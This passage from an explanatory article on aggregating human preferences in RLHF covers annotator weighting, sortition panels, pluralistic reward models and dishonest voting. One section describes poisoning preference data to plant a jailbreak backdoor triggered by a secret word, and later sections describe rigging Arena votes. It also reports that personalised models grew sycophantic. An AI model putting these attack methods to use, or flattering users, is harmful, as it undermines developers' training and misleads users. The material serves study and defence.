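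The proof assumes that people compare every pair of answers equally often, that data are unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score. In practice, annotators usually see a particular answer only once or twice, and the reward model has to generalise from similar ones, so its rankings tend to follow Borda count but may not match it exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooled votes rank answers by average benefit when disagreement is random and equally large for every answer. Careless taps may come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant case doesn't, because one group has much more at stake.

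Developers can use other voting rules. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry training penalty can make the scores respect majority votes. No set of scores can respect every majority when the majorities form a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback handles circles by training the chatbot to give a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about β/2.

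### When a few people cast most of the votes

Voting rules usually give each person one ballot, but reward model training counts each comparison. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that preferences that appear more often in the dataset have more influence in standard RLHF. An annotator who completes 500 comparisons therefore has about 100 times the influence of one who completes five.

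In a hypothetical pool of 100 annotators choosing between short and detailed answers, ten regulars do 45 comparisons each and the other 90 people do five each, so each group supplies 450. Eight of the regulars and 30 of the others prefer detailed answers. These 38% of annotators cast 8 × 45 + 30 × 5 = 510 of the 900 votes, or 57%. The reward model therefore learns to favor detailed answers, although most annotators prefer short ones. The labels from Zhou's mobile game showed that such an imbalance is realistic.

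The developer can fix this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator completed, which gives every annotator the same total influence. But a person who made one hasty choice then counts as much as someone who made 45 careful ones, so the developer may want to require a minimum number of comparisons.

### PRISM and the choice of people

Correcting for regulars doesn't settle whom to ask. Researchers can test how much that choice matters with PRISM, a public dataset that links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking Prolific members, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. They included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They spread the remaining places across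 world regions to keep countries with many Prolific members from dominating.

Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then had six conversations. Two were on any topic, two were about their values and two were about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep answers under 50 words so that length would have less effect on the ratings. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

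The ranking of the models depended on who was rating them and what the conversation was about. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well on controversial subjects and badly in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these moves may be chance, because the top-rated model among the top ten often differed from one random sample of 100 people to another.

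In another experiment, researchers tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew groups of participants at random, gave each group the model it rated highest, and checked how other people had rated that model. Larger groups were less likely to choose a model that the wider population disliked. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose worse models for the US sample as a whole than groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample did. Groups of 100 white Americans would have looked slightly better than the mixed groups to a developer who checked only the average for the whole sample, but they chose worse models for non-white participants.

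The model US participants chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Better sampling can show which model has the most support, but most people may still prefer a different one.

PRISM's participants are English-speaking crowd workers who are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and even its census-matched samples differed somewhat from the census. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the data and found that people rated identical replies inconsistently.

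### Quotas, weights and what they cost

A developer who wants annotators to resemble the public can set quotas. If a group makes up 20% of the public, the developer recruits until the group also makes up 20% of the annotators. Quotas are the cleanest repair, but filling them can be slow and expensive when few members of the group are on the platform.

Weighting uses only the answers already collected. Suppose the group supplies only 50 of 1,000 annotators, or 5% instead of 20%. Each member gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and everyone else gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The weighted sample now has the right proportions, but a fifth of the result depends on 50 people, so their mistakes and quirks count for more.

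The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a standard formula for this loss of precision. If w is each person's weight, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Here the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 50 × 16 + 950 × 0.709 = 1,474, so the effective size is 1,000,000/1,474, or about 679. The developer paid for 1,000 people's answers but gets about the precision of 679 equally weighted ones. For an evenly split vote, the 95% margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The loss of precision grows steeply as the group gets scarcer.

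| Group's share of 1,000 annotators | Weight of each member | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 900 |
| 5% | 4 | 679 |
| 1% | 20 | 215 |

The same formula shows how much relying on regulars reduces the effective sample size. If each annotator in the earlier example always votes the same way, each person's weight is the number of comparisons they made. The 100 annotators then have an effective sample size of only 900² / (10 × 45² + 90 × 5²) = 36.

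Weighting can change the scores a lot. Suppose 80% of the scarce group prefer B, compared with 40% of everyone else. Without weights, B gets 42% of the votes and A's score is 0.32 higher. With weights, B gets 48% and A's lead shrinks to 0.08, but A still wins. A minority can lose every comparison even when weighting gives it its proper share of the vote.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

Citizens' assemblies deal with the same problem by drawing members by lot, subject to quotas. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this method, called sortition, to PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. To represent the preferences of US adults, they set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They let each category differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target, and the largest panel they could form had 145 members.

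Many panels could meet the quotas. An algorithm sets the odds of drawing each one so that the person least likely to serve has the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. People with identical profiles get identical chances.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone and weighted each person by their chance of selection. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's over all possible draws. Both methods divide a person's weight among their comparisons, so people who make more comparisons have no extra influence.

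They compared these with training on the full dataset and on PRISM's own US sample. They used DPO to train Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. To test the results, they generated 40 questions for each of 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times.

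| Training data | People | Preference pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Rank (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Full dataset | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 5 |

With the largest model, the hard panel's answers beat those from the full dataset 61.8% of the time and those from the US sample 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's answers beat those from the full dataset only 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The ranking was the same at all three model sizes, and the soft panel's advantage over the full dataset grew with model size.

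Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values, but their design doesn't rule out other explanations. Every model received the same number of training updates, so those with less data made more passes over it, and the models' ranking follows the number of passes. The researchers noticed that the smaller datasets changed the models more. When they shortened the runs on the two smaller datasets to compensate, the ranking held and the gaps shrank a little. But the hard panel's run still made about 12 passes and the US sample's about seven. A model trained in the same way on 145 people drawn at random would have been a better control, but the study's five models did not include one.

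The theory also makes the hard panel's large lead puzzling. If demographic balance explained it, the soft panel should have done about as well, since it is designed to approximate the average of all such panels. The soft panel's small lead may have little to do with demographics. It may come from giving each person an equal voice, which the full-dataset run did not do.

The panel matched the US population on each of seven traits separately, but only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US group, and 27 were in the UK group. An AI judge also made all the final comparisons. The method looks practical, but the evidence that it captures the American public's values is weak.

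### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

All these repairs still give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each answer, wide where people are likely to disagree. They tested this on Anthropic data in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models then scored answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that used the bottom of each answer's range as its score did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. The conflict in this data came from giving annotators two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles conflicts between groups of people.

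*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group. The groups don't need to be labeled in advance, because the algorithm estimates which annotators have similar tastes, fits a reward model to each cluster, reassigns the annotators and repeats. It then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In a test on film reviews, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A single reward model produced very positive reviews and ignored length.

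Protecting the worst-off group can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose answer A is worth 8 to a majority of 80% and 2 to the minority, while answer B is worth 5 and 4. A has the better average, 6.8 compared with 4.8, but the method picks B because its lowest score is higher. The groups' scores must also be on the same scale to be compared. But votes determine only the gaps between scores, so a developer could add three points to all of one group's scores and make a different group look worst off.

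A small minority may also supply too little data to train a good reward model of its own. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and proposed having the groups' reward models share some learned features. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used annotators' identities to estimate how reliable each one is and to detect groups who consistently disagree with the majority. The paper tested this only on simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people judging how virtual robots move.

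The most direct way to avoid outvoting anyone is to give each user a personal model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in 2025 and had them talk to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model. The second added everyone's pooled PRISM ratings to the standard training, and the third also adapted to the participant's own ratings from two years earlier. The fourth was given a written description of the participant.

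| Version | Chosen after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. This suggests that pooling loses less than the theory might suggest, at least for these conversations. But each person had rated only a few conversations, which left little to learn from. The written descriptions also seem to have done badly partly because they led to shorter replies.

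Both versions trained on ratings were more sycophantic than the others and more likely to act like a friend. Participants rewarded sycophancy even after the researchers adjusted for length, so a personal model can please someone more without serving them better.

Personal models also need data that most developers don't have. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tries to adapt a reward model to people who aren't in its training data, using data from 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each. Leading reward models struggled on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test in which two answers are equally good in general but only one suits a particular user.

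### People and answers that were never there

Weighting can't make up for excluding people from the sample. PRISM excluded people who don't speak English, so a developer who wanted Indian preferences could only give more weight to the English-speaking Indians who took part. That helps only if people who speak just Hindi or Tamil share their preferences. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem, and they fix it by recruiting in other languages and through other channels.

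A similar problem arises when models don't produce the answers people prefer. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their replies leaned so consistently towards secular values and self-expression that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

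If a model writes four secular replies, even a perfectly representative panel can only choose its favourite secular reply. Researchers, most of them at Meta, found that four replies sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. They used this approach to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons. They also found that standard training methods could not learn these differences in values from PRISM's replies, despite its varied participants.

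### How much demographics explain

Quotas and weights rely on traits such as age, gender and education, which may be poor predictors of what a particular person prefers. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 annotators had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. The predictions improved a little when the model was given an annotator's demographics, and far more when it was told which annotator it was. For annotators the model had not seen in training, demographics made almost no difference. The small gain from demographics came mostly from annotators whose unusual combination of traits let the model recognize them as individuals.

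*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness but drew a different conclusion. In three datasets on offensive language, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's judgments of the same text. When the researchers gave language models the annotators' profiles and had them reason about the effect, accuracy on individual judgments stayed at about 59%, but the squared error in predicting the population's average judgment fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging largely cancels out individual quirks but preserves small differences between groups. Weighting aims to correct an average, so it doesn't need to predict individuals. Combining several traits may also help, as *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found.

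This answers the objection only in part, because small differences between groups also leave weighting with little to correct. In the example where 5% of annotators stand for 20% of the public, suppose the scarce group's support for B is only six percentage points higher than everyone else's. Weighting then moves the total by 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points, while the margin of error grows by 0.7 points. When the groups differed by 40 points, weighting moved the total by six. A developer should therefore weight by traits that matter for the question. Religion, for example, might strongly affect which advice people prefer about grief but have no effect on which advice they prefer about tomatoes.

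Much of the disagreement among annotators has causes that demographic weighting can't address. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the disagreements they studied in *Diverging Preferences* to causes such as vague requests or differences in taste about style. If a user asks for "a short history of Spain" and annotators disagree about what "short" means, having the chatbot ask the user would work better than rebalancing the annotators by age.

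### Choosing the population

Someone has to choose the population that the weights should represent, because a formula can't determine it. Sana and colleagues chose US adults. A company could just as reasonably choose its own customers, or everyone its chatbot might affect. If the group in the earlier example makes up 20% of US adults but only 5% of customers, each member would have a weight of 4 when the target is US adults and 1 when it is customers.

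The right target depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from those who have some authority to decide. When a pharmacist checks a drug dose, the developer wants evidence, and a representative sample of the public would do the job worse. When people decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, they act more like a small legislature, and their claim to decide depends on whom they represent. Random selection suits annotators with this authority, though some people would also give small minorities more influence than their numbers alone justify.

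A developer who leaves the data unweighted is still choosing whose preferences count, because each participant then counts in proportion to the number of pairs they completed. But the developer can let others choose differently. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank call for datasets that keep each annotator's choices separate and record background details. Most large public preference datasets have one annotator per item or merge the votes. With such separate records, a hospital whose patients are mostly over 70 could give older annotators more weight and train its own reward model, if enough of them had taken part.

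## How a few dishonest votes can shift the result

A contractor who has helped train models for various AI companies told Cox in September 2026 that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

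One person's random clicks have little effect in a large crowd, but a group that votes the same way is harder to dilute. The harm it does depends on what its members want.

### Carelessness, protest, self-interest and hostility

Careless voters click without reading, so they favour neither answer. Protesters read both answers and pick the one they think is worse, as the contractor sometimes did. Self-interested voters back whichever answer serves them, perhaps because they have bet on a model or want it to share their opinions. Hostile voters want to plant a particular fault in the model, and may vote honestly on everything else.

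The table shows how answer A does when such people cast 10% of the votes and everyone else votes honestly. It counts self-interested and hostile voters as a bloc that always chooses answer B.

| Who casts 10% of the votes | A's share if honest voters split 60–40 | A's share if honest voters split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest voters | 60% | 95% |
| Careless voters | 59% | 90.5% |
| Protesters | 58% | 86% |
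| A bloc for B | 54% | 85.5% |

On the contested pair, protesters do little more harm than careless voters, because they disagree with each other about which answer is worse. On the clear-cut pair, they do almost as much harm as the bloc. But a requester can also catch protesters most easily on clear-cut pairs, since they get nearly all the obvious questions wrong.

Random clicks shrink A's lead but never reverse it, however many there are. Protesters would need more than half of the votes to reverse it. A bloc needs far fewer. If a share p of honest voters prefers A and the bloc casts a share b of all votes, A gets (1 − b)p. The answers tie when this equals one half, which gives

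b = 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest voters favor A over B by 52–48, a bloc with just over 3.8% of all votes can reverse the result by voting for B. Out of 1,000 votes, the 962 honest ones split 500 for A and 462 for B, and the bloc's 38 create a tie. The bloc needs 16.7% of all votes if the honest split is 60–40, and 44% if it is 90–10.

A bloc can also affect training without reversing the result, because a reward model learns from the margin of the vote. If honest voters favor A by 60–40, a bloc casting 10% of all votes against A cuts A's lead in the reward model's scores from 0.41 to 0.16.

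### Five votes from a live pool

A live pool may supply only a handful of votes on each item. If the platform picks five people at random, a group that holds a share q of the pool fills at least three of the five places with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

A group that makes up 10% of the pool gets a majority on 0.9% of items, while a group that makes up 30% gets a majority on 16%. Tripling the group's size gives it a majority on about 19 times as many items.

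The group can influence many more items than this, because some honest voters will agree with it. If honest voters split 52–48 in favour of A, B wins a five-person vote 46% of the time. That rises to 56% when 10% of the pool always votes for B.

Fast responders have an extra advantage. If members of the 10% group are twice as likely as others to answer before the deadline, they fill about 18% of the places. They then hold a majority on 4.5% of items, five times as many as before.

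### Poisoned preference data

Data poisoning means deliberately supplying false training data to change how a model behaves. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a malicious annotator could use data poisoning to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset to mark harmful answers as preferred whenever the word was present. They then trained reward models and chatbots from Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

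The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Accuracy means how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of data altered | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the secret word | Did the backdoor reach the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

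Altering 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) had almost the same effect on the reward model as altering 1%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same throughout, so a developer running the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

Affecting the finished chatbot took about ten times as much false data as affecting the reward model. An annotator can mislabel the answers that train the reward model, but can't control the answers the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. The chatbot learns to give harmful answers only if it produces some during this stage and they earn high scores. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree. The share of false data needed fell to 3% when they ran the reinforcement learning twice over the data, or when they limited the attack to one harmful topic.

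They thought 5% was probably impractical for a real attacker. That seems right for a project with thousands of contractors, but less so for a small crowd that depends on regulars. In Zhou's mobile game, 16 players supplied nearly half of the labels, an average of about 3% each.

The experiment also gave the attacker several advantages. The same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers, nobody checked the labels, and the developer reused the attacker's prompts in reinforcement learning. Having a second person judge the answers would remove the first advantage. Other researchers have designed training methods that tolerate a limited share of altered comparisons, according to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025).

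Rando and Tramèr warn that the problem could be worse if developers automatically train on feedback from a product's users, though they didn't test this. Because so few people rate replies, a small group could have a lot of influence. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 2% of them rate replies. If another 1,000 people joined and rated dishonestly, they would be about 0.1% of users but nearly 5% of raters.

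None of these examples is a documented attack on a real training run. Rando and Tramèr altered an existing dataset themselves. Cox's contractor described an intention to sabotage models, but there is no evidence that any model changed. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because outsiders can't inspect companies' preference data and a chatbot with a successful backdoor would otherwise behave normally.

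### Rigging votes on Arena

Arena, known as Chatbot Arena when researchers first studied vote rigging there, is easier to examine because it publishes some of its votes. The site picks the two competing models at random and hides their names until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only these blind votes count towards the rankings, and anyone can vote as often as they like. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

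A dishonest vote on Arena could affect model training as well as the leaderboard. NVIDIA has used Arena votes to train the judge model that scores its models' answers, and Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models.

Some voters are careless. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, so these votes would be no better than chance. Surge AI sells expert annotation, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Some of the disagreements may also have been about taste.

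Some voters also have money at stake. Mousterou (2025) pointed out that the betting site Polymarket was using the leaderboard to settle bets on which AI model would be top on 31 January. Someone who had bet on a model could profit by voting for it. An unverified, anonymous claim to have done this later circulated online.

Software can help people vote for a favourite model despite the hidden names meant to make this hard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study that involved Arena's developers, found that software could recognise a target model's answers with about 95% accuracy. The researchers also simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. It took 696 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Near the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 dishonest votes were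 enough to lift one from 129th to 125th.

The second-placed model already had 20,071 votes, so the 696 dishonest votes made up only 3.4% of its new total. That is close to the 3.8% needed to reverse a 52–48 split. Both shares are small because both contests were close, with the top models having nearly equal scores. But the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast those 696 votes, because most battles didn't include the target model.

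*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's rank by also rigging battles it isn't in. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. If model T has often beaten model X, a vote for X over Y makes those earlier wins count for more and raises T's score. In a simulation with 20,000 new votes, rigging only the target's own battles raised it by about four places on average, while rigging every battle raised it by about ten. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a rank. Their main tests used older models around the middle of the table or lower, so the results give little evidence of how easily someone could take first place.

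### Arena's defences

Defences work mainly by making an attack more expensive. The 2025 study with Arena's developers breaks the cost into three parts:

total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of recognising the model

Requiring a login makes each account cost more, and limiting the prompts per account means an attacker needs more accounts. The researchers estimated that attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for recognising the model. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts in the simulation. That might deter someone with a small bet but not a large company.

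Statistical filters help less. Min and colleagues tested one that discarded a vote if past results gave the chosen model less than a 30% chance of winning. Their best vote-rigging strategies still moved a model up six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes for underdogs, which would make it harder for a model that had improved to rise in the ranking.

When the study with Arena's developers appeared in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently. The January changes barely affected the rankings. This suggests that the votes they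 removed did little harm, but it can't show how many dishonest votes the filters missed.

In March 2026 Arena also limited votes on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Previously, other members of its Discord chat community could vote. The change makes it harder for a group to concentrate its votes on one result, and the remaining voter knows what the prompt was supposed to produce.

A developer can also gain an advantage without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each have a random scoring error of about five points, the best score will be about ten points too high on average. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same concern about developers who enter many versions of essentially one model. Arena replied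 that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

### Exaggerating a sincere opinion

Annotators can also distort the result when they only want the chatbot to suit them better. Suppose three people rate how warm a chatbot should sound, from 0 to 100, and the developer uses the average. Their real preferences are 40, 50 and 70, which average 53. If the third person reports 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 63, closer to the 70 they want. The others then have a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction.

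People choosing between two answers can exaggerate a preference by picking the kind they like more often than they honestly would. Someone with a mild preference for warm answers might honestly choose them 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. If that person instead chooses them 95% of the time, the gap rises to 2.94.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a chatbot they like better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that several existing methods are not strategyproof, including MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group. In the worst case for one of the methods, a single annotator can make the chatbot almost useless to everyone else by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. For example, if the answers an annotator likes happen to have headings, claiming to love headings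 could pull the chatbot towards those answers.

Preventing this manipulation completely can make the result much worse for the annotators as a group. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by voting dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Suppose a method always follows one of ten annotators. That person values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, with an average benefit of 0.1, although B would give almost 1. In general, with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average benefit. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit, and adding annotators lowers it.

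Their compromise is to use the median. In the warmth example, the median is 50 whether the third person reports 70 or 100, so exaggerating gains nothing. The method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and then chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Annotators can still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on that gain halves each time the number of comparisons per person quadruples.

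This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know which features matter, each person's reward must be a weighted sum of them, and the chatbot must be able to adjust each feature independently. A real chatbot may not be able to make its answers more cautious without also making them longer.

The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One part of its error bound grows with k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Doubling the number of annotators therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant, or eight times as many in total. This would be difficult for a crowd like Rapidata's, whose typical member gives only a few answers.

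### Instant crowds and small teams

Large crowds and random assignment make it hard to target a particular item. Suppose five randomly chosen people judge each pair. Three colluders on a team of 20 would hold a majority on about one pair in 114. In a crowd of 5,000, 50 colluders would hold a majority on only about one pair in 100,000. If everyone does the same amount of work, one saboteur supplies 5% of the small team's data but only 0.02% of the crowd's.

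The crowd loses some of this advantage if one person can control many accounts, or if a few regulars supply most of the votes. A developer can limit each account's share of the data, but this does little against someone with hundreds of accounts.

Dishonest voting is easier to detect in a small team. Suppose 5% of comparisons have a known answer. A team member who completes 1,000 comparisons sees about 50 of these, so someone who usually picks the worse response soon stands out. An app user who completes only three comparisons has an 86% chance of seeing none. If that user does get one wrong, the platform can't tell whether the mistake was deliberate. It also can't ask an anonymous user to explain, and a deadline of a few seconds leaves no time for human review.

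Checks with known answers work best against protesters and careless voters. In both teams and crowds, they are less useful against someone who lies about only one subject or exaggerates a real preference. Vetting may not help much either, because testing whether applicants can do the work is easier than predicting whether they will come to resent it. Cox's contractor reported feeling guilty about the job at the start.

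Using a small team also changes whose preferences the developer collects. The study with Arena's developers notes that using known annotators gives more control over qualifications and incentives, but these annotators' judgments may not match those of ordinary users. It cites earlier research in which Mechanical Turk workers and schoolteachers rated the same kind of generated text very differently.

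## Whose preferences show up in trained models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the choices of a small team of annotators whom its researchers knew and could talk to, and it published a good deal about that team. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis showing that the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The most detailed evidence on how annotators shape a finished model therefore comes from an older model.

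### OpenAI's 40 contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and generally looked for at least 75% agreement, but this was a soft cutoff and they made the final choice subjectively. Because the law didn't let them hire by demographic group, they also asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech.

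Nineteen of OpenAI's annotators answered a voluntary survey. Fourteen were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a degree. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Ten respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, probably because the list of ethnicities had no South Asian option for the Bangladeshis. About half of the team didn't answer, so the true mix could be quite different. The annotators also changed from project to project. In a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 respondents were more likely to be White and American.

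Each of the 40 contractors had a lot of influence. Together they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so if they had split the work equally, each would have made between 5,000 and 30,000 comparisons, before OpenAI dropped the ties. In most cases only one person judged a given set of answers.

Ouyang and colleagues checked in two ways how much these particular people mattered. First, they hired more contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and kept their choices out of the training data. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. Second, the researchers split the original team into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people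 in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

That gap of 2.8 percentage points roughly measures how much a reward model learned about its own annotators' tastes rather than tastes the whole team shared. The gap is small, and it comes from an experiment that varied the annotators, which few studies do. But all five groups had passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the experiment can't show what a model would have learned from a team of retired people, or of people without degrees.

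Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and didn't present the result as human values in general. Their preferences shaped the result because they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers had some influence too, because most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the prompts were also skewed towards people in the company's social circle.

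InstructGPT's habit of hedging shows how the researchers' preferences could reach the model through contractors' choices. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

### Anthropic's most active workers

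Anthropic left more to its annotators' judgment. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers invited experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They didn't screen workers by how often they agreed with researchers, and a later check found that the two groups agreed on only about 63% of choices.

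When the researchers reviewed who was doing the work, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. If those 20 contributed equally and another 95 people split the rest evenly, then by Kish's formula for effective sample size, the 115 people would provide about as much information on the crowd's tastes as 31 equally active ones.

The researchers then read the most active workers' conversations and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. Their survey shows how the selected group differed from the general pool.

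| | General workers (115) | Selected workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over | 39% | 11% |
| High school or some college only | 35% | 18% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Women | 52% | 46% |

The share of older workers fell by almost three-quarters, although nobody had set out to select by age. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in education could be, since the selected group had only 28 people.

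The researchers thought at least one answer reflected the workers' nationality. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model described American law and American opinion polls. The researchers attributed this to training in English by workers based in the United States. That is plausible, but a model trained on a great deal of English text from the internet might have answered the same way without the workers' input.

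### Comparing models with American opinion

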